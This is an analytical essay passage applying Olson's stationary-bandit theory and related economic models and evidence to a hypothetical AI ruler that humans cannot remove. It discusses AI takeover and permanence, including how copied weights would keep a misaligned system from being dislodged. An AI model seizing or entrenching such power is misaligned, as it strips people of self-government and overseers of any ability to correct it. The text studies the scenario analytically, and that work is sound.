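# Olson's Stationary Bandit and the Encompassing Interest of a Permanent AI Ruler

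## Roving bandits, stationary bandits and a permanent AI ruler

In political economy, a stationary bandit is a robber who holds a territory, keeps other robbers out and takes a regular share of what the inhabitants produce. A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on. The American economist Mancur Olson, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), used the pair to explain how governments arise and why even a selfish ruler may do his subjects some good. Because a stationary bandit lives off each year's harvest, he benefits from leaving the villagers the means and the motive to grow the next one, while a roving bandit who will never return has no such incentive.

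Olson had kings, warlords and dictators in mind, but his reasoning also applies to an artificial intelligence that governed people and that no one could remove. If such a system depended on human work for as long as it ran, it might have reason to keep humans safe and productive even if it didn't care about them.

### The villager and the warlord

Olson begins with a villager in southern Italy whom the political scientist Edward Banfield quoted in a 1958 book. The villager favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and looks after it as an owner looks after a house: "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". The remark conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner gains from making his property productive. He wanted to know how much of the villager's argument was compatible with the case for democracy.

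Olson found an answer by chance while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. They conquered territory with armed bands, appointed themselves its lords, taxed heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng stood out for using his army against bandits and for defeating the fairly large force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits, which puzzled Olson at first. Feng had no more right to the money than White Wolf, and he kept taking it year after year, while the bandits moved on.

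The anecdote is historically shaky. *The Demand and Supply of Protection* (Yu, Chen and Lai, 2017) points out that Feng fought White Wolf in 1914, several years before he became a warlord. By Feng's own account, his troops fired 200,000 rounds in one of those battles and inflicted only 200 casualties. As a warlord, he fought different bandits, the Red Spear in Honan province. He also didn't stay in most places long enough to tax them much, since the territory he controlled changed from year to year. Feng is therefore a doubtful example of a stationary bandit, but the theory does not depend on him, because Olson derives it from the incentives of robbers and their victims.

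### Why disorder leaves little to steal

Olson's argument starts from a population with no ruler. A farmer who loses his grain to thieves has no reason to grow more next year. As Olson restates the argument in *Power and Prosperity* (2000), a criminal who is one among many takes all the money in any till he robs, because he bears only a tiny part of the damage his thefts do to society. He would gain nothing by restraint, since the next thief could take whatever he left. When every thief reasons like this, people produce little, and there is little to steal.

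Everyone in such a country would gain from peace, but Olson thinks only small groups agree on it. Peace is a public good, which means it benefits everyone in a territory whether or not they helped keep it. A man who stands guard takes on all the work and risk himself but receives only his own share of the benefit.

A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the group matters. Suppose a month of guard duty costs a farmer 100 in lost work. In a society of a million people, his guarding saves everyone together 10 million, but his own share is only 10, so he stays at home. In a band of 50 people, it saves only 10,000 in total, but his share is 200, so he stands guard.

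Hunter-gatherer bands usually have 50 to 100 people, or a few families. Each family can see whether the others are doing their part, and can stop cooperating with those that aren't. Anthropologists find that such bands generally keep the peace by consensus, and many have no chief. But Olson says no one has ever found a large population that obtained order through an agreement among its members.

He adds that nobody had much reason to subjugate a hunter-gatherer tribe either, because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to justify guarding him. On this account, ruling other people for gain became worthwhile once farming gave them a surplus to take.

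### What a bandit gains by settling

Suppose one gang is strong enough to hold a valley and keep every other gang out. Its leader could go on seizing everything he finds, which would keep the valley as poor as before, or he could take a fixed share of each harvest and leave the rest alone. If he takes a fixed share, the farmers know what they will keep, so they plant. They can also save for an ox or a ditch, because no one else will rob them. The next harvest is then bigger, and the leader collects more from it.

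In Olson's example, a bandit who cuts his rate of theft from 95 percent to 90 doubles the share of output his subjects keep, from 5 percent to 10. He collects more in total if output then rises by more than about 5.6 percent, and doubling the reward for work might well raise it by much more.

The leader protects his subjects for the same reason he shows restraint. A dead farmer pays no tax and a maimed one pays little, so the leader benefits from forbidding murder and maiming. He will also pay for other public goods, such as a road, when they raise taxable income enough to repay him. Olson calls this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", borrowing Adam Smith's image for how people who pursue their own gain can benefit others without intending to. The gains from order are so great that the bandit who provides it becomes far richer than he could have by raiding.

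Olson believed that governments of large populations normally began in this way, and that rulers themselves supplied the claims of divine right and popular consent. From the empire of Sargon of Akkad, more than four thousand years ago, to the reign of Louis XVI, most people lived under autocrats who taxed them for selfish purposes, yet civilisation still advanced a long way.

### The rancher and his cattle

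The settled bandit has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total income large enough that he gains from raising it. The size of such an interest is the share of any extra income that goes to whoever holds it. A pickpocket in a city of a million people has practically no such interest. A Mafia family with a monopoly on crime in one neighbourhood has a substantial one, although it competes with the government's tax collectors for the same incomes. A ruler who alone can tax or steal in his domain has a larger one still, and the larger his share, the more he will spend on public goods.

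The other half of Olson's theory, under the heading "The Grasping Hand", explains how much the ruler takes. A self-interested ruler raises taxes, whatever they cost his subjects, until he reaches the revenue-maximising rate, above which people produce so much less that total receipts fall. Olson disagrees with the Italian villager here, arguing that an autocrat is like someone who owns all the wealth in a country, including its people's capacity to work, and can charge a monopolist's price for the use of any of it.

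An autocrat also wants more than one person can eat or wear. Versailles and the Taj Mahal were expensive, but Olson thought autocrats cost their societies most through their desire for military power, international prestige and larger domains. The Soviet Union's dictators used a large share of the country's output to satisfy their preferences.

Some political scientists call such governments "predatory states". Olson rejected the metaphor because a wolf does nothing for the elk it preys on. The autocrat in his theory is more like a rancher, who gives his cattle water and protection because of what he will get out of them. Olson insisted that any sound model of autocracy must include both the ruler's care for his subjects and his extraction from them, meaning that he takes output or resources without giving equal value in return.

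Olson argues that people live better under a stationary bandit than they would in anarchy. They would live better still under a government that spent more on public goods than is in an autocrat's interest, and the article as a whole favors democracy.

### A ruler that does not die

Old age and the threat of a coup shorten a human autocrat's time horizon, which is how far ahead he expects to benefit from what he rules. Olson remarked that subjects who cry "long live the king" therefore have good reason to mean it. He thought short horizons did so much damage that autocracies would rarely perform well for more than a generation.

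An AI ruler here means an AI system that holds final governing power over people who cannot remove it. Such a ruler might be free of both weaknesses. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how. Software does not age. A trained system consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which can be stored in many places at once, so an enemy who destroyed one copy would achieve little. The system can move to new machines when the old ones wear out.

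A permanent AI ruler needs no heir, because it can go on ruling. If it changes as it learns, someone can reload the original version to check that later versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it, as happens today.

Copying could also reduce the danger of a coup. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI to closely imitate his personality. He could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Real dictators have to govern through officers and ministers who have their own ambitions and may turn on them. MacAskill concludes that a regime staffed by copies could persist indefinitely if no one outside interfered. This condition is hard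 to meet, because the regime would have to dominate the rest of the world or hold defences that no rival could break.

MacAskill is mainly concerned with how long values can last once machines enforce them. His leading example is an AI that upholds a constitution written by the dominant power of the day, an outcome he considers likely enough to matter, though not certain. Backups and copies would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, including those of a misaligned system, whose goals differ from the ones its makers or subjects would want it to have. The hardest misaligned system to dislodge would be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

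In Olson's terms, a permanent AI ruler looks like the most secure stationary bandit possible. No rival taxes its territory, and neither death nor a disputed succession ends its interest in the future. Because it can tax all later output, anything it destroys now reduces its own future revenue. It could be indifferent to human beings and still do best when they are alive, at peace and hard at work. Thompson (2025) draws this inference in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* for a superintelligence without rivals, which he expects to tax humanity rather than take everything it has.

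### What the inference takes for granted

For the argument to carry over from a king to a machine, four things have to be true of the machine.

A long future restrains an AI ruler only if the ruler is patient enough to give weight to later gains when it makes decisions now. An agent can last for a very long time and still give those gains little weight.

An AI ruler also has to need what people produce. The bandit in the valley does not grow his own grain, so his income falls when the farmers stop working. If an AI ruler's own machines supplied everything it used, a fall in human output would not reduce what it had, and it would have roughly as little to gain from its subjects as an ancient raider had from captives who could barely feed themselves.

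A self-interested ruler will keep people productive only if it gains more from their work than from any other use of the land, water, energy and minerals they use. It can tax the work people do with these resources, or take the resources for its own purposes. This choice hardly comes up in Olson's basic story, where the bandit increases his income through his subjects' work.

Finally, the ruler has to want wealth or something wealth can buy. Olson assumed rational self-interest throughout. He called this assumption a caricature, but thought his results would probably hold under a more realistic account of human motives. A king who cares mostly about glory still needs revenue to pay his army. An AI system's goals might be much stranger than a king's and still require a large income. But if its goals concerned the subjects themselves, such as their obedience, a bigger harvest would do little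 to advance those goals.

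## How much a self-interested ruler takes and how much it provides

Olson's story of the settling bandit explains why a selfish ruler leaves people part of the harvest and spends something on them, but not how much. He later worked out the amounts with the economist Martin McGuire. In McGuire and Olson (1996), *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, the ruler chooses how heavily to tax and how much to spend on public goods, and cares only about the money left over. The version below follows McGuire's (2001) restatement in *Failures in Governance*.

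### The ruler's two decisions

Let G be the amount the ruler spends on public goods such as courts, roads and protection from thieves. Let Y(G) be potential output, which is what people would produce if taxes did not discourage them. Potential output rises with G, but each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before.

Taxes do discourage people, so they produce only part of what they could. If the ruler takes a fraction t of all income, people produce a fraction r(t) of potential output, and r(t) falls as t rises. National income is then r(t) · Y(G). The ruler collects a fraction t of that, pays for the public goods and keeps

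t · r(t) · Y(G) − G.

It chooses t and G to make this amount as large as possible.

Take the tax rate first, with spending held fixed. Y(G) is then just a number, and the ruler wants the rate at which t · r(t) is highest. A rate of zero brings in nothing, and so does a rate so high that nobody works, so the best rate lies somewhere in between. Raising the rate slightly has two effects on revenue. The ruler takes a bit more of each unit of income, but there is less income to take it from. It stops where the two effects cancel, which is where

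r(t) + t · r′(t) = 0.

Here r′(t) is the rate at which r changes as t rises, and it is negative. The solution is the revenue-maximising tax rate. G does not appear in the condition, so the rulers of a well-run country and a neglected one would choose the same rate, as long as their subjects respond to taxes in the same way.

Once the ruler has set the rate, it receives a share t of any further rise in national income. One more unit of public goods raises that income by r(t) · Y′(G), where Y′(G) is the extra potential output. The ruler pays 1 for the unit and gets back t times the increase, so it goes on spending until

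t · r(t) · Y′(G) = 1, or r(t) · Y′(G) = 1/t.

Under the reciprocal rule, a ruler who receives a share s of national income funds public goods until the last dollar spent raises that income by 1/s dollars. In Olson's example, an autocrat who receives a third of any increase stops when his last dollar raises national income by three dollars. He would refuse to build a road that cost one dollar and added two, because he would get back only 67 cents.

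### A worked example

To see what the two rules imply together, suppose an economy has Y(G) = 20√G and r(t) = 1 − t, so that each percentage point of tax reduces output by one percent of potential output. McGuire uses the same functions with 64 in place of 20, which makes every amount about ten times larger and leaves the tax rates unchanged.

The ruler wants to maximise t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 0.5. At a tax rate of 40 or 60 percent it would collect 24 percent of potential output, and at 50 percent it would collect 25 percent. If taxes reduced people's work less, the ruler's best rate would be higher.

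At a tax rate of 50 percent, the ruler keeps 5√G − G, where G is spending on public goods. This is largest when G is 6.25. Potential output is then 50, but national income is only 25 because the tax discourages half of that output. The ruler collects 12.5, spends 6.25 on public goods and keeps 6.25, leaving its subjects with 12.5.

Since the ruler takes half of national income, the last unit it spends should raise national income by 2. At this tax rate national income is 10√G, which rises by 5/√G for each small unit of extra spending, and that equals 2 when G is 6.25. Changing G by a whole unit in either direction would leave the ruler slightly worse off. Raising it to 7.25 would add 1.93 to national income, and the ruler's half of that, 0.96, would not cover the cost of 1. Cutting it to 5.25 would save the ruler 1 but lose it 1.04 in revenue.

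### Rulers who also earn an income

Olson compared this autocrat with a democratic majority. To avoid giving democracy an unfair advantage, he assumed that the majority's leaders were as selfish as the autocrat and would buy votes with other people's money. The majority still takes less, because its members also earn incomes in the market, which high taxes reduce.

Olson's simplest example has a revenue-maximising tax rate of one third and a majority that earns a third of the country's market income. At that rate, the last dollar of tax collected lowers national income by three dollars. An autocrat gains that dollar but loses a third of the three dollars in other tax receipts, so he breaks even. The majority loses the same dollar of receipts, plus a dollar of market income because it earns a third of that income. It loses two dollars to gain one, so it would do better with a lower rate.

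In general, a ruling group that earns a fraction f of market income, and collects tax at rate t from everyone else, has a total share of

s = f + (1 − f)t.

An autocrat has no market income, so his share of national income is the tax rate, t. In another of Olson's examples, a majority earns three fifths of national income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself. Its share is four fifths, so it stops when the last dollar it transfers reduces national income by $1.25.

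The same reasoning implies that narrow interests are dangerous. A typical American lobby represents less than one percent of the country's earning capacity, so Olson calculated that it has reason to stop seeking favours only when they cost society at least a hundred times what it gains. He therefore warned against assuming that every democracy redistributes less than a dictatorship. The comparison favours democracies governed by large majorities, but small parties and lobbies often decide policy.

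Applying the formula to the made-up economy shows how quickly a stake in the market changes a ruler's behaviour.

| Who rules | Tax rate | Spent on public goods | National income | Transferred to the rulers | Kept by earners after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| A group earning a quarter of market income | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 | 3.7 | 29.6 |
| A group earning a third or more | 25% | 14.1 | 56.25 | 0 | 42.2 |

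The group in the last row transfers nothing to itself, although it could. As a ruling group's market share grows, it wants lower taxes and more public goods, until the taxes it is willing to levy only just pay for the public goods it wants. McGuire and Olson call a group beyond that point a "super-encompassing" interest. They prove that such a group treats everyone else as well as itself and provides the same public goods as a government acting for the whole population. The threshold of one third comes from the made-up functions, but their model always has some threshold short of the whole economy.

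In this economy, a government acting for everyone stops spending on public goods when the last unit raises national income by 2. The autocrat stops at the same point, but for a different reason. The autocrat has spare revenue and wants to keep it. The government acting for everyone has spent all its revenue, so it can buy more public goods only by raising taxes, and higher taxes discourage work. If it could raise money without discouraging anyone, it would keep spending until the last unit raised national income by only 1. It would then spend 100 on public goods and leave people with 100.

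The prediction that an autocrat provides fewer public goods is less certain than the prediction that he taxes more. In the model in McGuire (2015), *Invesment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, people choose how much to work, and an autocrat may spend more on public goods than a government acting for everyone would. His heavy taxes can shrink the tax base so much that he gains by spending more to rebuild part of it. His subjects would still prefer the other government because it chooses the combination of taxes and spending that is best for them.

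These results seem to offer some hope about an AI ruler, but they depend on the model's assumption that everyone pays the same tax rate. A ruling majority holds back because its own members also pay the tax it imposes on others. An AI ruler would look like a super-encompassing interest if its machines produced a large part of a country's output and depended on the same roads, power lines and public order as everyone else.

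McGuire imagines a government that cares only about its home population and can tax a second population, which he calls a colony, at a separate rate. However well it treats its own people, it taxes the colony at the revenue-maximising rate and invests there only as much as an autocrat would. An AI ruler could presumably easily distinguish human earnings from the output of its own machines. If it taxed only the humans, they would be in the colony's position, and the size of the AI's own economy would not lower their taxes.

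### A model without a future

McGuire and Olson's model is static, covering only a single period, so, as Skaperdas (2011) points out in *Proprietary Public Finance*, they made no formal argument that a ruler who expects to stay takes less than one who expects to leave. The ruler of the made-up economy would choose a tax rate of 50 percent even if it knew its rule would end the day after it collected the tax.

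The order of events limits how much the ruler takes. The ruler announces a tax rate, and people believe the announcement and only then decide how much to produce. McGuire spells out this sequence in his later paper, where the government moves first, the citizens respond and the game ends. He leaves aside how far ahead the government plans.

Suppose the ruler could change the tax rate after the harvest, when it has already paid for the public goods and its subjects hold 25 units of output. For that one year, it would do best to take all 25. Its subjects would then expect the same next year and plant very little, which would matter to a ruler that was staying and cared about next year's revenue. The model assumes that the ruler keeps to the rate it announced, but whether it does depends partly on its time horizon. Olson conceded in 1993 that his account of the autocrat was somewhat too optimistic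 because it implicitly assumed that the autocrat had an indefinitely long planning horizon and that the subjects believed this.

An AI ruler's long life therefore does not make it more restrained in this model. Testing whether it could would require a model in which ruler and subjects interact repeatedly, and which specifies how much the ruler values later revenue relative to what it could seize today.

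Debs (2010) observes in *Economic theories of dictatorship* that Olson's model also makes the simplifying assumption that a ruler's policies do not affect how long it stays in power. Real dictators sometimes ruin their economies to stay in office, for example by moving officials around so often that none can build a following. A ruler that no one could remove would not need to do this, so the assumption suits a permanent AI ruler better than a king.

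### Compared with what?

The ruler in the made-up economy is better than no ruler because output, 20√G, is zero without public goods (G). But this result assumes that nobody produces anything under anarchy, and anarchy could be less bleak.

Skaperdas models anarchy as a population divided between producers and bandits. Producers keep a larger share of what they make if they spend more time guarding it, and in his example they do best to spend half their time on guard. People switch between the two occupations until both yield the same income, which happens when half the population are bandits. If a full-time producer whom nobody robbed would make 1 unit, then 100 people under anarchy produce 25 units in total, and each ends up with a quarter of a unit.

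A single ruler then takes over and hires 20 of the 100 as guards. Banditry disappears, the other 80 produce, and output rises to 40. But the producers still spend half their time protecting what they have, now from the ruler, and they and the guards still get a quarter of a unit each. The ruler takes the whole gain of 15 units. If the ruler is better at extraction than the bandits were, the subjects end up worse off than under anarchy. In one version of the example, they keep 4/27 of a unit each, or about 0.15.

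The two models disagree because McGuire and Olson assume that subjects trust the tax rate the ruler announces, while Skaperdas assumes that subjects keep only what they can physically hold on to. Skaperdas's assumption seems closer to the situation of people under an AI ruler far stronger than they are, unless something makes the ruler's promises believable. Under that assumption, even a ruler that greatly increased output might leave its subjects no better off than before.

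In McGuire and Olson's model, too, people are worse off under a selfish ruler than under self-government. In the made-up economy, they keep 12.5 under the autocrat and 42.2 under a government acting for everyone. They therefore lose almost 30 under the autocrat, who gains only 6.25 from the arrangement.

Self-government isn't always available, however. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, find that self-governing communities are best for the people in them but have trouble surviving near predatory states. Such communities depend on voluntary contributions to defence. These contributions shrink as a group grows, so the communities stay small. A small community surrounded by larger predators has to spend so much on defence that its members are worse off than a predator's subjects.

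The most likely outcome in their model is several competing lords, who use up the gains from order by fighting one another. Ordinary people may then be as badly off as they would be without a state, or worse. By their own account, the model leaves out the complex institutions of modern representative democracy, so it explains why self-government was rare before the last two centuries better than it describes the choices open to a democracy now.

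Perhaps an AI ruler could take its revenue and let people run their own affairs beneath it. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, examine a similar arrangement, in which an autocrat lets a democratic local government tax and spend as it likes. They prove that the local government would choose to do nothing.

The made-up economy shows why. Suppose an elected government adds one percentage point to the autocrat's 50 percent tax. The increase raises about 0.25 in revenue. It lowers national income by 0.5, but the public goods it funds raise national income by the same amount. People pay about 0.25 more in tax and produce no more than before. A lower tax would help them, but the elected government has no power over the autocrat's rate.

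Whether people would be better off under an AI ruler therefore depends on what it replaces. If it displaced working democracies, the model predicts a large loss for the people in them, even if the ruler maintained order and built roads. If the realistic alternative were a war among several AI systems or human warlords, each seizing what it could, the same ruler might be an improvement. Olson argues that a stationary bandit is better than roving bandits, so anyone who uses his argument to favour an AI ruler has to show that people would otherwise face roving bandits.

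## Evidence from warlords, kings and dictators

States were the first to keep statistics, so almost no figures exist on how the earliest rulers took over from roving bandits. Economists testing Olson's theory have to find places where armed groups still settle and tax the residents, or compare kings and dictators from more recent centuries.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

In the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of large areas in the east, and many armed groups moved in. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) describes one of them, the NDC-R, which controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. The group counted the inhabitants, collected a monthly poll tax and punished theft. It set its 10 percent tax on businesses to compete with the Congolese state's rate, and had its own logo and anthem.

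His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages to find out when such groups settle. Village elders and randomly chosen households helped them reconstruct each year's events from 1995 to 2013, in the villages and at 411 mines an average of ten hours' walk away. He then looked at what armed groups did when the world price of a mineral rose.

In 2000 the coming launch of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place to put their money. Gold is much easier to hide than coltan. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, which porters carry out in heavy bags, but only one to ten grams of gold. Miners often swallow the gold to get it past the tax collectors.

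When coltan became valuable, armed groups settled at the mines, blocked the roads out, taxed each load and guarded the miners. This happened mainly near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out. When gold became valuable, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent their money. The groups sold work permits, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect the taxes.

Sánchez de la Sierra combined control, taxation and protection into an index measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much places typically differ. Doubling the US price of coltan raised the index at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in gold villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

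These results support Olson's idea that a bandit settles where there is something to tax regularly, and they show that his decision depends heavily on whether he can see what he would tax. An AI ruler with good surveillance would presumably find few things as hard to tax as gold. But winning a monopoly was violent. In 2000 the share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas.

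People also didn't always gain from a bandit who stayed. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by the cattle households acquired, the weddings villagers held and how many people moved in. Bandits may choose villages that are already getting richer, so he used a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw to estimate the effect of their rule. Rule by a militia raised welfare by about 0.7 standard deviations. Rule by outside groups, which represented foreign ethnic interests, had no reliable effect, though these groups guarded mines about as often as the militias did.

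He thinks the difference arose because the militias cared more about the population. The evidence for this is mixed. Regional militias account for most of the gain, yet households considered them legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, hardly more than the 17 percent for outside groups. If he is right, though, a selfish bandit can settle, tax and protect people without leaving them any better off, because the bandit takes whatever his protection adds.

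The price rises changed how much armed groups could take, but did not directly change how long they could expect to keep taking it. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, tests the effect of this time horizon. By 2009 armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting a number of remote villages. An international military operation then permanently ended their ability to tax these villages, and the same groups began violently plundering them. In a later version of the paper, Henn and colleagues report that this did not happen where the government negotiated with the rebels. But negotiating weakened the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

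This is strong evidence for Olson's claim about time horizons, because the same bandits behaved differently once they had no future in a village. An AI ruler that expected to lose power soon would face the same temptation. But the operation cut the bandits' horizon to almost nothing, so it can't show whether a ruler who expects to last for centuries would take less than one who expects to last for decades.

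### Thirty checkpoints on one road

Olson's bandit keeps other thieves out, which should make him more moderate than several thieves who share the same victims. Suppose 100 truckers would use a road if it were free, and each extra dollar in tolls keeps one of them at home. A single collector would do best to charge $50. If several collectors each set their own toll, none cares about the income the others lose when a trucker stays at home, so together they charge more.

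| Independent collectors | Total toll per trip | Trips | Collectors' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $67 | 33 | $2,222 |
| 30 | $97 | 3 | $312 |

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) tested this model in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips and observed more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. The drivers knew who the surveyors were, but the officers apparently took them for assistants. The payments came to about $40 a trip. That was 13 percent of the trip's cost and more than the driver and his assistant earned.

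A peace agreement had just ended a 30-year civil war, and the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh. It withdrew none from neighbouring North Sumatra, which the same roads cross. On one road the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 30 to two or three. Officers in North Sumatra then raised their prices, and the average payment at a checkpoint there rose by roughly 5 to 8 percent for every 10 percent fall in the number of checkpoints along the route.

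The increases made up for only part of what the missing officers had collected. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80 percent cut in checkpoints reduced drivers' payments at checkpoints by 51 percent. If one boss had set all the prices, the total should not have changed, because he would already have been charging the most profitable amount. Most of their estimates for the whole route could not rule out such a boss. The comparison between districts gave clearer evidence against a single boss, because drivers paid more to cross a district when it had more checkpoints.

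Payments on this road also rose by 16 percent between the start and end of a trip. A driver who has nearly delivered his cargo has more to lose by refusing to pay, so the last officers can ask for more. A ruler who raises taxes after the harvest takes advantage of farmers in the same way.

The study tests Olson's premise about monopoly but not his premise about the ruler's time horizon. It suggests that a population would pay less to one AI ruler than to several AI systems that taxed it without coordinating.

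### Kings who hope for an heir

Olson thought a king who cared about passing on his throne would plan further ahead. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) looked for signs of this among 2,097 leaders who held power between 1874 and 2004. They counted leaders as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, and 6.4 percent met that definition. They also recorded whether a legislature, courts or some other body strongly limited the leader's power.

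Where these limits were weak, economies grew by an average of 1.92 percent a year under hereditary leaders and 0.89 percent under other leaders. The gap widens to about 1.8 percentage points when Besley and Reynal-Querol compare leaders of the same country and allow for differences in income and period. Where the limits were strong, growth did not clearly differ between the two groups, and it averaged 1.94 percent under non-hereditary leaders. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn that these figures do not prove that hereditary rule causes growth.

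Their explanation also differs from Olson's in a way that matters for a ruler no one can remove. In their model, a small group of powerful people, such as nobles or generals, decides whether a leader's child may succeed him. Governing well costs the leader an amount c, and the child's succession is worth B to him. If he governs well, the group accepts the child in any case. If he governs badly, it accepts the child only if the child happens to be popular, which has probability p. He therefore governs well when

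(1 − p) · B > c.

Suppose B is 10 and c is 3. If p is 0.5, governing well is worth 5 to the leader, which is more than c, so he does it. If p is 0.9, it is worth only 1, so he doesn't. If nobody could stop the child from succeeding him, p would be 1 and the leader would gain nothing by governing well.

An AI ruler that no one could remove would be in this last position. It might still have Olson's reason to govern well, because it would collect taxes on later output, but it would not have to fear dismissal. We can't tell from the growth figures alone which of these reasons influenced real kings. Dismissal was probably a threat to them, since dynasties were more likely to lose power after bad years. The risk of losing power was 4.7 percent in an average year, and it was 2.6 percentage points higher when growth over the previous five years had been one point lower.

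### Dictators who stay too long

In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) found that economic growth in Africa and the Near East was lower the longer a dictator had been in office. They studied 58 countries between 1960 and 2009 and estimated that each extra year a leader had spent in office lowered annual growth by 0.13 percentage points, or about 2.6 points a year after 20 years. Inflation also rose with time in office, and democratic institutions got worse. On a simple reading of Olson, a country should instead do well under a dictator who has already lasted for decades.

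The study found no clear effect on growth in oil states, and the effect was weak or absent in countries with a long history of statehood. Adding Latin America to the sample made the effect smaller.

Years already served are also a poor measure of the years a ruler expects to have left. A dictator of 80 who has ruled for 40 years has few left, and Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that ageing dictators turn from stationary bandits into roving ones for this reason. They also suggested that a dictator stops trusting what people tell him because he knows they are afraid to bring him bad news. In the journal version, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014) kept this second explanation but replaced the first with the idea that power changes a dictator's personality.

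Old dictators may do damage because they expect to die soon, a problem an AI ruler that did not age would avoid. Or they may do damage because nobody tells them the truth, in which case frightened human subjects might mislead an AI ruler too, although it could watch them more closely than any dictator has.

Besley and Reynal-Querol found a small effect in the other direction. In their worldwide sample, average growth was 0.056 percentage points higher for each extra year of a leader's total time in office. The two results may be compatible, because fast early growth may keep a leader in office longer, and he may then do worse as he gets older.

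Some dictators stay in power by damaging their economies to hold back rivals. Debs predicts that dictators will encourage growth when their military position is very strong or very weak, but not when it is in between. His example is Mughal India, which prospered under the conqueror Akbar and decayed under Aurangzeb, who fought costly wars. It then seems to have done relatively well under even weaker emperors.

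But one empire is weak evidence for this. Debs also reports a study by Besley and Kudamatsu that suggests the opposite, since it found that dictatorships grew faster where the clique around a leader could replace him fairly easily.

*Resilient Leaders and Institutional Reform*, a study of leaders since 1875, found that those who were harder to replace were less likely to accept strong limits on their power. Security in office may lengthen a ruler's time horizon, but it also makes him less likely to accept the kind of limits under which economies grew fairly well even with ordinary leaders.

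### Princes, merchants and a puzzle about taxes

De Long and Shleifer (1993), in *Princes and Merchants*, used the growth of cities to compare prosperity under absolute princes and more limited governments in Europe before the Industrial Revolution. They expected economies to stagnate where a prince could arrest or ruin property owners at will, and to prosper where a constitution restrained him or merchants governed. Cities did grow more slowly under absolute princes. In its *Paper Summary*, AI Impacts states their conclusion as "Freer societies have faster economic growth."

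Many of these princes had inherited their lands and hoped to pass them on, so they were about as stationary as human rulers can be. Their long-term interest in a territory did not make up for the lack of limits on their power. But De Long and Shleifer compared them with limited governments, which Olson also considered better than autocracy, so the comparison does not test his claim that people do better under a stationary bandit than under roving ones. It also does not isolate the effect of a prince's time horizon.

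Olson argued that people do better under a self-governing majority because it taxes them less than an autocrat would. De Long and Shleifer likewise thought that city-states run by merchants had lower taxes than those ruled by princes. But historians have found that cities like Florence imposed much higher taxes than feudal states, according to *European City-States and Economic Growth* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If so, princes may have held back growth by making property insecure, even where their official taxes were low.

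The same puzzle appears among modern countries. Economist Eli Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* compares government spending with a democracy index in 162 countries. It estimates that, in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 percent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 percent. Democracies also had higher tax burdens.

Dourado's figures count against the prediction that autocrats tax more, but official figures don't measure everything a ruler takes. A democracy's pensions count as government spending even though the money goes back to the public. A dictator can print money, take bribes or seize a business without recording any of it as tax. Some autocrats may also tax less than they would like because they can't see what people earn, just as the armed groups in Congo couldn't see how much gold a miner had found. To defend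 Olson's prediction, someone would have to measure everything rulers take and show that autocrats take more in total.

Dourado also groups secure and insecure dictators together, so the comparison doesn't show whether a dictator with a long time horizon taxes less than one who expects to lose power.

### Mortal, removable and dependent on people

All the rulers in these studies were mortal. The longest spell in office in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data was 46 years, and Besley and Reynal-Querol's hereditary leaders stayed in office for 11.5 years on average. Applying these results to a ruler that might last for thousands of years is a large extrapolation.

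Other people could also remove these rulers. A militia could lose its mine to a stronger group, and Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 after 42 years in power in Libya. The risk of removal gives a ruler a reason to take what he can now, but it can also make him afraid to govern badly. These effects are hard to separate in human data, because a ruler who becomes harder to remove usually gains both a longer horizon and less to fear. We therefore can't tell from the data how a ruler would behave if removal were impossible.

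Every ruler in the sample needed human workers and soldiers. The armed groups in Congo could tax coltan only because miners dug it up. The NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators, and it ran campaigns to win civilians' support and attract volunteers. Even Stalin and Mao, who wanted much more than revenue, could not rule without soldiers and officials. Oil makes a ruler less dependent on his subjects' work, and slave plantations gave owners extreme control over their workers, but neither eliminated the need for human workers and guards.

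## A model of a superintelligence that taxes people instead of robbing them

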